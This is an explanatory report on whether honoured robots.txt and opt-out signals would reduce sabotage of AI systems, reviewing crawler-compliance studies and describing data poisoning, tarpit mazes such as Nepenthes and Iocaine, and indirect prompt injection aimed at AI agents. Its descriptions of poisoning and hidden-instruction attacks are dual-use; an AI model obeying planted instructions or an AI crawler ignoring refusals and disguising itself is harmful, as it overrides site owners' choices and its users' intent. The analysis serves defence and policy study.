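# Would honoured machine-readable refusal signals reduce sabotage of AI systems?

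## What refusal signals are and how they might reduce sabotage

A refusal signal is a notice, in a standard form that software can read, by which the owner of a website or a work refuses to let others use the content, or visit the site, for a given purpose. Website owners, artists and publishers now address such notices to AI companies, mostly to keep their material out of training data. Some people go further and sabotage AI systems, which means deliberately trying to make them worse, costlier to run or unsafe to use. They lead the companies' data-collecting programs into endless junk pages, alter pictures so that a model learns the wrong thing from them, or hide instructions in a web page for an AI system to follow. Some of them had refused first and believe that AI companies took their work anyway. If the companies obeyed the refusals, there might be less sabotage and less harm from it.

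No study has directly tested whether honoured refusal signals reduce sabotage, and the team behind Nightshade, a program that alters images to corrupt models trained on them, has given conflicting hints. According to DailyAI, the team has written that Nightshade can "help deter model trainers who disregard copyrights, opt-out lists" and similar notices. This suggests that companies that honour such notices are not the target. But Ben Zhao, a member of the team, called opt-out lists a "mirage of consent" in *Fighting back against AI piracy with Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng*, an episode of the podcast Big Brains, because companies don't have to respect their own lists and nobody could prove a breach.

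People also disagree about what AI companies owe to those who refuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, wrote in December 2023 that it believed collecting web pages for AI training was lawful, but that a lawful practice may still be rude and that site owners could use a tool for signalling their wishes. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* argues that any opt-out scheme is unfair to creators and ineffective. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which looks after the long-term technical design of the internet, brought several of these camps together in September 2024. Some participants feared that refusals would deprive AI developers of data, while others saw AI as a threat to whole industries. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) says that both sides quickly agreed that the existing muddle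 of opt-outs harmed them.

### How a robots.txt file works

The best-known refusal signal is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that lists, for named crawlers, the paths they may not fetch. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages in bulk, for search, AI training or both. The file was introduced in 1994, after some crawlers in 1993 and 1994 had overloaded servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly, and others had run scripts with side effects, such as voting. The developers of most crawlers agreed on a remedy on a mailing list, and Martijn Koster wrote it up in *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994). In his *ANNOUNCE* message of 3 July 1994, Koster reported that most crawlers in operation used the method or had developers who had promised to support it soon.

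A file that refuses AI training at one company might have four lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first line addresses GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect pages for training. The slash in the second line matches every path on the site, so GPTBot may fetch only robots.txt itself. The asterisk in the third line stands for every crawler the file does not name. The fourth line disallows the folder /drafts/ for those crawlers and leaves the rest of the site open to them, so a search engine can still index it. The general rules do not apply to a crawler that has its own rules, which is easy to get wrong. If the second line read "Disallow: /photos/", GPTBot would be allowed to fetch the drafts.

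A website owner who wants to allow search engines but block AI companies therefore has to address each company by name. If a company runs several crawlers, the owner has to address each one separately, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *Google, Anthropic and others to support new AI crawling opt-out standard*. About 13% of 668,523 websites in a September 2026 sample had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

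The four lines don't block crawlers. The server sends both the file and the pages to whoever requests them. The crawler has to look up its own name, work out which paths the rules exclude and skip them, and it does this only if its operator programmed it to. An operator can leave that step out or run the crawler under another name. Koster wrote in 1994 that the standard was "not enforced by anybody". In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a formal version, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, which doesn't provide for enforcement either. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they advise owners who need real control to use something like a password. They also warn that a list of forbidden paths shows every reader where those paths are.

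Robots.txt also applies to a site rather than to an individual work. Whoever runs the server writes the file, so an illustrator who posts on someone else's platform may have no say in it, and a copy of her picture on another site falls under that site's rules. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives. The art platform DeviantArt proposed a "noai" tag in a page's code, and the company Spawning introduced ai.txt, a file that software checks when it downloads an image or other media for training. Owners can also write a refusal into the image file, but programs that shrink files or protect privacy routinely remove such data.

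European copyright law gives some refusals legal force. It has an exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text and data, which includes much AI training. A rightholder can exclude a work from the exception with a statement called a reservation of rights.

A refusal signal counts as honoured only if the party it addresses reads and obeys it in practice, whether or not a law requires this. A published policy is not enough. By this test, the shared training opt-out that several AI companies backed in October 2026 was at first a promise, because none of them had said yet that it was reading the signal, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

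### What a site may refuse

Most refusals are meant to prevent training. A company copies a page once, and the text or picture helps shape a model that may stay in use long afterwards. OpenAI treats a rule against GPTBot as a refusal of training specifically.

A site may also object when an AI system fetches a page to answer someone's question. The program that does this is called a user-triggered fetcher. OpenAI's is ChatGPT-User, and OpenAI says that because a user triggers each visit, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Google says its own user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules".

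An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by visiting pages, using tools and taking actions. It may fill in a form or place an order, whereas a fetcher only reads pages. A shop might be glad for a chatbot to quote its prices but not want an agent to use its checkout. Google lists its agent, Google-Agent, among its user-triggered fetchers, which generally ignore robots.txt.

AI companies also send out search crawlers, which build an index in advance for later answers. A page collected for one use may also serve another. OpenAI lets a site admit its search crawler and refuse GPTBot, but if a site admits both, the company may use a single crawl for both search and training. Liu and colleagues point out that a page fetched to answer one user's question could also enter the training data if the company trains on its conversation logs.

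### Forms of sabotage and the motives behind them

Data poisoning means placing material where an AI company will use it for training, in order to damage or steer the resulting model. A tarpit generates endless pages that keep a crawler busy and fill its storage with worthless text. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an AI system will read, so that the system does something its user did not ask for. Any of these can be conditional sabotage, which is designed to spare anyone who obeys the refusal signal. The simplest way is to put the trap in a folder that robots.txt disallows.

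Blocking is not sabotage under this definition, because a server that recognises a crawler and returns an error withholds a page without damaging anything. Nightshade does count, because its makers say they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data, and the definition includes raising costs. They might dislike the word "sabotage", since they also say that their goal "is not to break models".

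Poisoned data affects the models trained on it, tarpits affect crawlers, and hidden instructions mostly affect the fetchers and agents that read a page on a user's behalf. Even if a company honoured every refusal of training, its agents would encounter as many hidden instructions as before.

The standard taxonomy of attacks in computer security is by NIST (2025), the American standards institute. According to the OECD's summary, it records whether attackers target a system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data, what access they have, and what they know about how the system learns. Defenders need all of this, but to guess whether attackers would stop if AI companies left them alone, one needs to know why they started. Four motives seem to cover most cases.

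The case for honouring refusals rests mainly on reducing grievances. People may be aggrieved because crawlers ignored their refusal or because the crawlers cost them money. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, cite accounts of sites that went offline under thousands of download requests from programs associated with AI companies. The two complaints have somewhat different remedies. Honouring refusals addresses the first, but an owner with an overloaded server mainly wants fewer requests, which a company can provide by crawling more slowly even where nobody has refused.

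Other saboteurs want payment. The Nightshade team hopes to make unlicensed data so costly that licensing images from their creators becomes "a viable alternative". Honoured refusals give these saboteurs only part of what they want. They gain something to sell, because a company that respects a refusal must either pay or do without the data, and Liu and colleagues think licensing deals are probably why some sites have lifted their restrictions on AI crawlers. But a company may well do without. At the IAB workshop, one AI vendor remarked that "there are plenty of tokens available" (tokens are the fragments of text on which models train) even if many owners opt out. An artist whose work is left out in this way still earns nothing from it, so she has the same reason as before to make unlicensed data costly.

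People who oppose AI as such want nobody to build these systems, or at least want development to slow down. They cannot express that through a notice on their own website. A company that honours the notice still trains on everyone else's pages.

The remaining motives are profit, crime and pranks, none of which begins with a refusal. The network company Cisco lists fraud, data extraction and spreading malware among the purposes of indirect prompt injection. Someone who plants instructions to rob an agent's user wants the agent to visit, so they would be unlikely to post a refusal signal.

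### From obedience to less sabotage

For obedience to change what saboteurs do, four premises have to hold:

1. The signal can express what the person wants to refuse.
2. AI companies obey it.
3. Site owners can see that the companies obey it.
4. A material share of saboteurs would then stop, or never begin.

All four premises have to hold for the same people. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise holds for 75% of would-be saboteurs, independently of the others. All four would then hold for about 32% of them (0.75⁴).

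Owners already lack an effective way to express some common wishes. Robots.txt cannot cover copies on other sites, and an owner who would accept any use except a military one has no workable way to get that exception honoured. A model draws on everything it has learned, whatever the task, as Nottingham and Krishnan explain, so the company would have to leave the page out or build a separate model for each set of conditions. Evidence on whether companies obey is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that most large AI companies respected robots.txt, while Kim and colleagues found that compliance fell as the rules became stricter.

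Site owners can't easily tell whether a company has obeyed their refusal. An owner can search the server's log for visits by GPTBot and check them against the network addresses OpenAI publishes for it, which distinguishes the real crawler from impostors. Kim and colleagues attribute some apparent disobedience by otherwise respectful crawlers to other programs using their names, so an owner may blame a company that complied. Server logs also don't show what a company does with a page after fetching it. Participants at the IAB workshop cited the lack of any way to monitor compliance more often than any other cause of distrust, and some thought distrust was the main reason more sites were blocking AI crawlers. If distrust leads owners to block crawlers, it may also lead some to poison training data, including owners whose refusals the companies have respected.

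How many saboteurs would stop depends on the mix of motives, and nobody has counted them.

The motive effect is the fall in the number of traps because people have less reason to set them when companies respect their refusals. For example, a forum owner might take down her tarpit once AI crawlers stop overloading her server. This effect depends on all four premises, and it benefits even companies that ignore refusals, since they also face fewer traps. But one company that keeps ignoring refusals can give people a reason to keep setting traps, and companies that obey may then run into poison meant for their competitor.

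The avoidance effect, in which harm falls because an obedient crawler never reaches the trap, requires much less of the saboteur. It needs only a signal that can express the refusal and a company that obeys it. A sample file in the 1994 standard keeps crawlers out of a folder that the accompanying comment describes as "an infinite virtual URL space", where a disobedient crawler might have gone on fetching for ever. Nobody had built that folder to do harm, but a tarpit works the same way. The effect depends on a rule against fetching, however. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that an obedient crawler still requests the page under the shared training opt-out, which governs only what a company does with a page. The crawler could therefore still get stuck in a tarpit, although the company would keep any poison it brought back out of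 training.

When a company leaves out sites that refuse, it also changes the make-up of its training data, which is called a composition effect. If newspapers refuse and spam sites do not, spam becomes a larger proportion of the data. Poisoned pages can become a larger proportion in the same way. Suppose a hundred of a million pages are poisoned, and the owners of 300,000 clean pages refuse while the poisoners do not, as criminals or pranksters would not. The hundred poisoned pages are then among 700,000, so their share rises from one in 10,000 to one in 7,000. If the poisoners are instead people with a grievance who did refuse, their pages are left out too and the share falls.

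## Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

Most of the training crawlers that large American AI companies run under their own names obeyed robots.txt when researchers tested them. The crawler of the Chinese company ByteDance did not, and the results for Apple's crawler conflict. Much of the automated traffic to websites comes from programs that hide who runs them, so nobody can say what share of AI crawling respects refusals.

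### The Duke experiment

Kim and colleagues at Duke University ran the most detailed controlled test, using traffic logs from 36 Duke websites with about 3.9 million requests. Logs alone don't show how crawlers would respond to a different rule, so the team also put four versions of robots.txt on one busy site, one after another, for two weeks each. One version was a baseline, one set a crawl delay (a minimum wait between a crawler's requests), one permitted only a single path, and the strictest disallowed the whole site.

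The team scored each crawler's compliance from 0 to 1, based on the share of its requests that followed the rule in force. Under the crawl delay, a request counted as compliant if the crawler had waited long enough since its last one. When robots.txt permitted a single path, requests for that path counted as compliant. Under the full ban, only requests for robots.txt itself did, so a crawler that requested the file 10 times and other pages 90 times would score 0.1.

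Average compliance was 0.618 for the crawl delay, 0.314 for the single permitted path and 0.261 for the full ban. Taken at face value, about three in four requests broke the full ban. Crawlers that gather data for search-engine optimisation complied best, search engines' own crawlers were among the worst, and AI crawlers came in between.

Individual crawlers differed much more than these averages suggest. Under the full ban, GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot all scored 1.000, meaning they fetched robots.txt and nothing else. PerplexityBot, from the AI search company Perplexity, scored 0.202. Apple's Applebot scored 0.043 and ByteDance's Bytespider 0.028. Headless browsers, which are web browsers run by a program with no visible display, scored lowest at 0.011. A Duke webmaster could therefore have used robots.txt to keep out GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but it would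 apparently have done almost nothing to stop Bytespider.

### How far the scores can be trusted

A low score doesn't always mean disobedience, because a crawler may be working from an old copy of the file. The formal standard by Koster and colleagues lets crawlers reuse a saved copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours. Suppose a crawler takes 1,000 pages on the first day of the ban because its saved copy still permits them. It then reads the new file, stops, and checks the file once a day for the remaining 13 days. Its score is 13 divided by 1,013, or about 0.013, which is lower than Bytespider's even though this crawler has fully followed the standard. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing when in the two weeks the forbidden requests came.

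The averages also give busy crawlers more weight. Under a full ban, an obedient crawler makes hardly any requests, so it barely affects the average. Suppose two crawlers would each normally fetch 1,000 pages. One obeys the ban and requests only robots.txt, ten times, while the other fetches its 1,000 pages. Half of the crawlers obeyed, but the average is about 0.01 because only 10 of the 1,010 requests complied with the ban. A crawl delay distorts the average less because an obedient crawler keeps fetching pages, only more slowly. A crawler that visits rarely will also comply with a delay even if it has never read robots.txt. Some of the drop from 0.618 to 0.261 would therefore have appeared even if crawlers were equally willing to follow every rule.

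Impostors lower scores too. If somebody's script calls itself Applebot and ignores the ban, Applebot's score falls.

Stale copies and impostors can only lower a score, so the perfect scores of GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot are more reliable than the low ones. But a crawler that visited once, read robots.txt and never returned would also score 1.000. The experiment also covered only one university site, and crawlers may behave differently on a small forum or an artist's portfolio.

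### Two sites that refused from the start

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of stale copies by building two new websites that refused crawlers from the beginning. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk rule, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers listed individually. The team linked to both sites from pages it controlled and logged every visit from September 2024 to March 2025. It also compared visitors' network addresses with those published by the companies or linked to the same crawlers by other people, which made it harder for impostors to distort the results.

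Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed robots.txt: Amazonbot, Applebot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta's Meta-ExternalAgent, OpenAI's search crawler OAI-SearchBot, and CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers train on. Bytespider requested robots.txt but took pages anyway, so its operator can't claim ignorance of the refusal. ChatGPT-User visited once without requesting the file. The team had not triggered that visit and could not explain it.

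The two experiments agree on most of the crawlers they share:

| Crawler | Duke score under full ban | Behaviour on the two test sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 1.000 | obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | 1.000 | obeyed |
| Amazonbot | 1.000 | obeyed |
| PerplexityBot | 0.202 | did not visit |
| Applebot | 0.043 | obeyed |
| Bytespider | 0.028 | read the file and disobeyed |

Applebot is the exception, and the reason can't be determined from the published scores. It could have been using an old copy of Duke's robots.txt, or other programs could have been using its name. Either would be consistent with its compliance on sites that had never allowed it. Apple may also have crawled the busy university site more aggressively than two obscure new ones.

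Liu and colleagues also compared what companies promised with what their crawlers did. Among the training and search crawlers whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt, every one that visited during the experiment complied. ByteDance had published no such promise for Bytespider. PerplexityBot and three other crawlers whose operators had made the promise never visited, so the experiment could not show whether they would comply.

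User-triggered fetchers obeyed robots.txt much less often. In November 2024 the team asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to visit the test sites, and both read the file and stayed out. But most third-party apps in ChatGPT's app store did not use compliant crawlers. The team automatically asked 5,000 of the most popular apps to fetch a page and found 23 distinct third-party crawlers behind them. Only one read robots.txt and obeyed it. Twenty never requested the file, one usually didn't, and one requested it incorrectly because of a bug.

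The good result for ChatGPT is probably out of date. PPC Land reports that OpenAI removed its commitment to follow robots.txt for ChatGPT-User in December 2025.

### A billion requests to a decoy site

A company can obey a refusal only if it has read it, so one might try to judge crawlers by how often they request robots.txt. In *Feeding the Crawlers*, a talk at the Internet Engineering Task Force's July meeting in Vienna, Silvers (2026) presented such counts from a site designed to attract as many crawlers as possible. The site belongs to a fictitious company, and its archive has tens of billions of possible addresses. When a crawler requests one, the server generates a page from prepared text, using the address to select the text. Silvers published a valid robots.txt and did not slow or block any crawlers.

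In five months the site served a billion requests, of which about 1.8 million were for robots.txt. A selection of the counts:

| Company | Crawler | Requests for robots.txt | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | 5 | 150,735,816 |
| OpenAI | OAI-SearchBot | 194,888 | 170,080 |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | 244,916 | 63,110,939 |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | 1 | 32,633,521 |
| Meta | Facebook scraper | 104,157 | 91,116 |
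| Google | Googlebot Mobile | 1 | 5,530,934 |
| Google | Googlebot | 8,210 | 20,090 |
| Amazon | Amazonbot | 137 | 41,629,223 |

(The totals seem to leave out requests for robots.txt, since two crawlers requested that file more often than their totals would allow.)

GPTBot requested robots.txt about once for every 30 million pages, and ClaudeBot once for every 258. At OpenAI, Meta and Google, one crawler requested the file thousands of times while another took millions of pages and hardly requested it. Each of these companies probably fetches the file with one program and shares it with its other crawlers, so the counts don't show that OpenAI ignores the file and Anthropic respects it. GPTBot could not have kept to the 24-hour limit on saved copies on its own, because it made only five requests in five months and the site has at least 25 subdomains, each with its own robots.txt.

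The counts also can't show whether these crawlers obey robots.txt unless the file disallowed them. Silvers describes the file only as "valid", which would be true even if it allowed every crawler. It probably did allow them, since the aim was to attract crawlers, and in that case GPTBot broke no rule by taking 150 million pages. If the file had disallowed GPTBot, these would be by far the most violations anyone has recorded for that crawler, and they would contradict both controlled experiments.

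The decoy shows how much worthless text an obedient crawler will collect when no rule excludes it. GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which fully obeyed robots.txt in both experiments, together collected more than 210 million generated pages.

### Figures from companies that sell crawler controls

More recent figures come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the results. TollBit charges AI companies for access to publishers' sites and helps publishers turn away those that don't pay, so it benefits if publishers think robots.txt is failing. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that the share of AI requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that TollBit put the share at 30% by the last quarter of 2025.

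The ninefold rise in a year is in bypasses as a share of all AI requests. That share goes up whenever more publishers refuse, even if no crawler changes its behaviour. For example, if a fetcher ignores robots.txt and spreads its requests evenly over 100 sites, 10% of its requests are bypasses when ten sites disallow it, and 30% when thirty do. Publishers on TollBit's network were adding refusals during this period, so the rise doesn't by itself show that compliance collapsed.

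Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls fell by around 15% while fetches to answer users' questions rose by around 33%, according to Digiday. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed address as a bypass, including requests from user-triggered fetchers whose operators openly say that robots.txt may not apply to them. ChatGPT-User had the highest rate, with 42% of its fetches coming from sites that had disallowed it. Part of the rise in recorded bypasses therefore reflects a dispute about what robots.txt covers. An aggrieved publisher may not care whether the file applies, but companies could keep their existing promises and still make many of these visits.

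On European sites, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed addresses in the first half of 2026, according to TollBit figures reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. That is about half TollBit's earlier rate, but the two aren't comparable because the earlier figure counted requests rather than fetchers and wasn't limited to Europe. ChatGPT-User fetched forbidden pages from almost half of the European sites whose robots.txt files named it, and Bytespider and Youbot had similar rates. A low count for a newer fetcher may be weak evidence of compliance because, as PPC Land points out, a bot can't violate a rule that sites haven't written. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User.

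TollBit's customers are also unusual. In June 2025, 73% of one group of its publishers disallowed GPTBot. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 startups in October 2026 and found that 82% named no AI crawler and only 3.2% disallowed any training crawler. Startups are no more typical than publishers, because they want AI systems to find them, but a bypass rate from sites that mostly refuse AI crawlers can't be generalised to the whole web.

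The evidence is uncertain even for publishers. TollBit's 2026 figures cover 3,906 of them, 456 in Europe, and suggest that AI bots ignore robots.txt nearly three times as often at the median European site as at the median North American one. AI bots also visited the European sites more. But Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reports that staff at Cloudflare and DataDome, which also sell protection against bots, did not see the same gap in their own traffic data. They were describing how much traffic arrives, not whether it obeys robots.txt, so their comments don't refute TollBit's compliance figure, but they do suggest that the result depends on which company's customers are measured.

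*What is GPTBot?*, from another vendor, Known Agents, gives a much more favourable figure: GPTBot followed robots.txt 98.6% of the time across thousands of websites, as of 29 October 2026. Known Agents sells bot analytics and tools for writing robots.txt files, so it has some interest in making the file look useful. But its figure is consistent with both controlled experiments, and it doesn't contradict TollBit's 30%, which combines training crawlers with fetchers whose operators never promised to obey robots.txt.

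### What a site owner can see

A site owner can't determine a crawler's average compliance from her own log, which lists requests, each with a network address and whatever name the program sent. Some services help her sort these requests. Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* (2025) describes a page that identifies crawlers requesting paths the owner has disallowed. Such a tool can catch a crawler that gives its name and breaks the rules. An obedient crawler leaves almost no trace, so the owner may easily overlook its compliance when many other programs keep sending requests.

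In *AI web scrapers* (2025), a site owner describes adding a robots.txt file that disallowed Scrapy, a free scraping tool, and a couple of the other busiest programs. A day later, the site received 146,434 requests in 15 hours. Scrapy still made 34,123 of them. Another 26,825 came from programs that identified themselves as randomly varied versions of the Safari browser, and 5,374 came from programs that gave no name. Amazonbot, ClaudeBot and GPTBot together made less than a tenth of the requests, so even if all three had stopped, the owner could easily have concluded that refusing was pointless.

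Some of the disguised traffic probably belongs to AI companies. Silvers attributes a quarter of the requests to the decoy site to crawlers for Qwen, the AI models of the Chinese company Alibaba. The crawlers were disguised as Chrome users arriving from a Google search, and at one point they overwhelmed the server. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts a similar case at Perplexity, which Cloudflare documented in August 2025. Programs that didn't identify themselves and kept switching networks fetched pages from sites that had disallowed Perplexity's declared crawler. This damages trust more than a crawler that openly ignores robots.txt, because it suggests that the company used its named crawler to appear compliant. However, Cloudflare sells tools for detecting such traffic, so it had a reason to publicise the case.

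An AI company can also use another firm to fetch pages. TollBit (2026) describes firms that rent out headless browsers for AI agents to control, and others that fetch pages to order and advertise that they can get past anti-bot tools. It reports that many of these vendors don't obey robots.txt by default. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, appears to request pages from the user's own computer, so the requests come from a home internet connection and carry an ordinary browser name. A company's own crawler might score 1.000 in every experiment while the company gets the same pages through a vendor, which no test of named crawlers would detect.

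Site owners can't tell from their server logs whether some refusals are honoured. An owner who wants to keep pages out of Google's AI training but in its search results disallows Google-Extended in robots.txt. No crawler uses that name. Googlebot still fetches the pages, and Google is supposed to keep them out of training. Liu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Apple. They also found that Meta uses the same crawler names for training and for users' requests, so an owner who sees Meta-ExternalAgent in a log can't tell which purpose the visit served.

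Companies that carry much of the web's traffic disagree about how much of it is automated. Cloudflare says bots first outnumbered people in June 2026, with 57.5% of web page requests, while the French technology group Thales dates this to 2023, according to Fortune (2026). A website owner with a single log has far less evidence. If she blames OpenAI or Anthropic for visits by somebody's anonymous script, better behaviour by either company would do little to change her mind. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, most of the artists who had just learned what robots.txt was did not expect AI companies to respect it.

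Many site owners block AI crawlers without waiting to find out whether they obey robots.txt. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found that 1,433 of the 10,000 most popular websites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers at the server. Only 35 of those sites had also named the crawlers in robots.txt. Most of the others had published no refusal addressed to Anthropic that it could honour, and a crawler that gets an error message can't show that it would have stayed away if asked.

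## Nepenthes and other traps for crawlers that ignore robots.txt

Blocking a crawler can backfire. Gergely Nagy, a Hungarian programmer who runs his own web server, used to answer unwanted crawlers with error messages. He told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that some of them came back in greater numbers and better disguised. When he sent them pages of nonsense instead, they took the pages and behaved a little better. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes the same problem, which a tarpit avoids: blocking a bot can alert its operator, who then changes tactics.

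A programmer who goes by Aaron B. released the tarpit Nepenthes, named after a carnivorous pitcher plant, in January 2025. Nagy modelled Iocaine on it and named it after an undetectable poison in *The Princess Bride*. Cloudflare announced AI Labyrinth on 19 March 2025. Such traps are older than AI crawlers. A reader of the tech news site OSnews recalled a script called webpoison from the mid-to-late 1990s, which fed endless junk pages to programs that collected email addresses for spammers.

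### How a tarpit works

A simple crawler downloads a page, adds the links on it to a list, and works through the list. In a tarpit, all the links lead to more tarpit pages. If each page has 20 links, the first page adds 20 addresses to the list, those 20 pages add 400 more, and the fifth round adds 3.2 million. The server generates each page from its address, so it doesn't have to store any of them. The same address always returns the same page, which makes the tarpit look like a collection of ordinary files.

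Nepenthes also sends its pages slowly, which wastes the crawler's time and keeps it from overloading the server. Site owners can fill the pages with text that looks a little like English. To generate it, Nepenthes counts how often each word follows another in some sample text, picks a starting word at random and keeps adding a likely next word. Nagy uses the same method in Iocaine, with samples that include *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Brave New World* and the script of *Bee Movie*. One of his pages included the words "guard would suddenly appear from round the table". Aaron B. hopes that such text will damage the models trained on it, although companies may well filter it out before training.

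Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth leads crawlers through AI-written pages unrelated to the site being crawled. The pages present real scientific facts because Cloudflare didn't want to spread misinformation, so the maze wastes the crawler operator's computing power without training the model on false information. Cloudflare also uses the maze to identify bots, since a person is unlikely to follow four links into it. It records the visitors that do and uses the records to improve bot detection for all its customers.

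Iocaine identifies bots in another way, by the addresses they request. Every address in its maze contains a string of characters that appears nowhere else, so a visitor who requests one must have got it from the maze. Nagy uses this to catch crawlers that run inside real browsers and are otherwise hard to tell from people.

Critics doubted from the start that such mazes would trap a modern crawler. Somebody claiming to run an AI company wrote on Hacker News that a tarpit like Nepenthes was easy to avoid. Aaron B. disputed this in 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, citing several million lines of access logs. On OSnews, a reader who had written a similar program thought that simple pattern matching could detect every page of such a maze, and another reader pointed out that crawler operators could drop sites full of traps without losing anything.

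The decoy site that Silvers ran in 2026, partly inspired by Nepenthes, gives Aaron B. some support. The largest AI companies' crawlers kept fetching its generated pages by the million. But Silvers made the site look like a real company's and returned each page in about ten milliseconds, so crawlers might leave a slow maze of babble sooner. He also spread the pages over many subdomains, 16 of which drew between 9.3 and 10.5 million requests each. Silvers suspects that many crawlers apply their fetching limits to each subdomain as if it were a separate website. If so, they would fetch far fewer pages from a tarpit on a single small site.

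A tarpit also puts load on its owner's server. When Nagy gave his interview, his server was handling about 260 requests a second, 99% of them from bots, and Iocaine was using about a quarter of one processor core. A maze page can take much less computation to produce than the real page it replaces, but the maze can also attract more traffic. In one attack, bots looking for images requested maze addresses at about 4,000 a second and knocked Nagy offline for a few hours. He reduced the load by having the server drop the connection whenever a request contained the telltale string.

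### Which crawlers enter the trap

A maze in a folder that robots.txt disallows is conditional sabotage. Obedient crawlers never enter the folder, so the avoidance effect protects them completely. If the site owner instead links to the maze from her home page and doesn't disallow it in robots.txt, obedient crawlers enter it too, even though she never asked them to stay out.

As described, AI Labyrinth comes closest to the first arrangement. Cloudflare adds invisible links with a "nofollow" tag, which asks crawlers not to follow them. According to Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth*, bots that respect no-crawl instructions "will safely ignore this honeypot". In its announcement, the company also promised to show the links only to suspected scrapers and to let verified crawlers browse normally. This protection differs slightly from that of a disallow rule, because a crawler that obeys robots.txt but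 follows nofollow links could still enter if Cloudflare wrongly suspected it.

Aaron B. did not limit Nepenthes to crawlers that ignore robots.txt. He wrote on the tool's web page, as quoted by OSnews, that it targets crawlers gathering text for language models but will "eat just about anything that finds its way inside". OSnews warns that using it will get a site removed from search results, which would be unlikely if owners disallowed the maze in a robots.txt rule that search engines obey. The documentation of Iocaine 1.1.0 also describes Nepenthes as trapping crawlers through links to the maze.

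Site owners can add the missing robots.txt rule themselves. One OSnews reader advised hiding the babble in pages that robots.txt disallows, hoping that Google would obey the rule and AI scrapers would ignore it. *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025), a blog post by a user of the tool, describes disallowing the whole site so that the tarpit affects only crawlers that ignore "the big STOP sign".

With Iocaine, an owner doesn't need to link to the maze, because the server decides what each visitor gets and can return a junk page when a crawler asks for a real one. The default rules described in Iocaine's *Quickly Mark & Kill* can send every crawler on a public list of known AI crawlers into the maze. They also catch visitors that claim to be an ordinary browser but fail a simple check. Neither rule checks whether a crawler has obeyed robots.txt, although United Nations University describes Iocaine as poisoning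 crawlers' data "for daring to ignore robots.txt".

A site could therefore allow GPTBot in robots.txt and still feed it junk. If the owner disallows GPTBot, GPTBot will stay away, as long as the server sends it the real robots.txt and not a page of babble. So the same program can be conditional sabotage on one site and unconditional sabotage on another.

Blackhole for Bad Bots is a simpler trap than a maze. According to Perishable Press, it bans any bot that follows a hidden link disallowed in robots.txt. This is blocking rather than sabotage, but crawlers that obey robots.txt avoid the ban, just as they would avoid a maze behind a disallow rule.

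| Trap | How a crawler enters | When obedience protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | follows a link to the maze | if the owner disallows the maze in robots.txt |
| Iocaine | requests any page and matches a rule for unwanted visitors | if robots.txt disallows the pages it would have requested |
| AI Labyrinth | follows an invisible link | if it also respects nofollow tags |
| Blackhole for Bad Bots | follows a hidden, disallowed link | always |

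GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed full bans in both controlled experiments, so a maze behind a disallow rule probably doesn't harm them now. Only companies that currently ignore robots.txt would avoid more of these traps by starting to obey it.

Traps that pick out crawlers by name also give crawler operators a reason to hide those names, because a crawler that gives its real name is sent into the maze, while one that passes for a person may get the page it requested. Nagy tries to catch disguised crawlers too, but the incentive remains on sites with weaker detection. The more operators hide their crawlers' names, the harder it is for site owners to see which companies obey robots.txt.

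### What builders and users want

*Nepenthes tarpit* describes a trap that leaves crawlers alone if they obey robots.txt. Its builder had a grievance against "nasty LLM crawlers" and would get everything the file asks for if they obeyed it.

SourceHut, a site where programmers store and share code, mainly wanted to stay online. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, its founder, DeVault (2025), wrote that he was spending 20% to 100% of his working time each week on AI crawlers and that the site had dozens of brief outages a week. He added that the crawlers ignored robots.txt and came from tens of thousands of network addresses under random browser names. He blamed AI companies, although visitors disguised like this are hard to trace.

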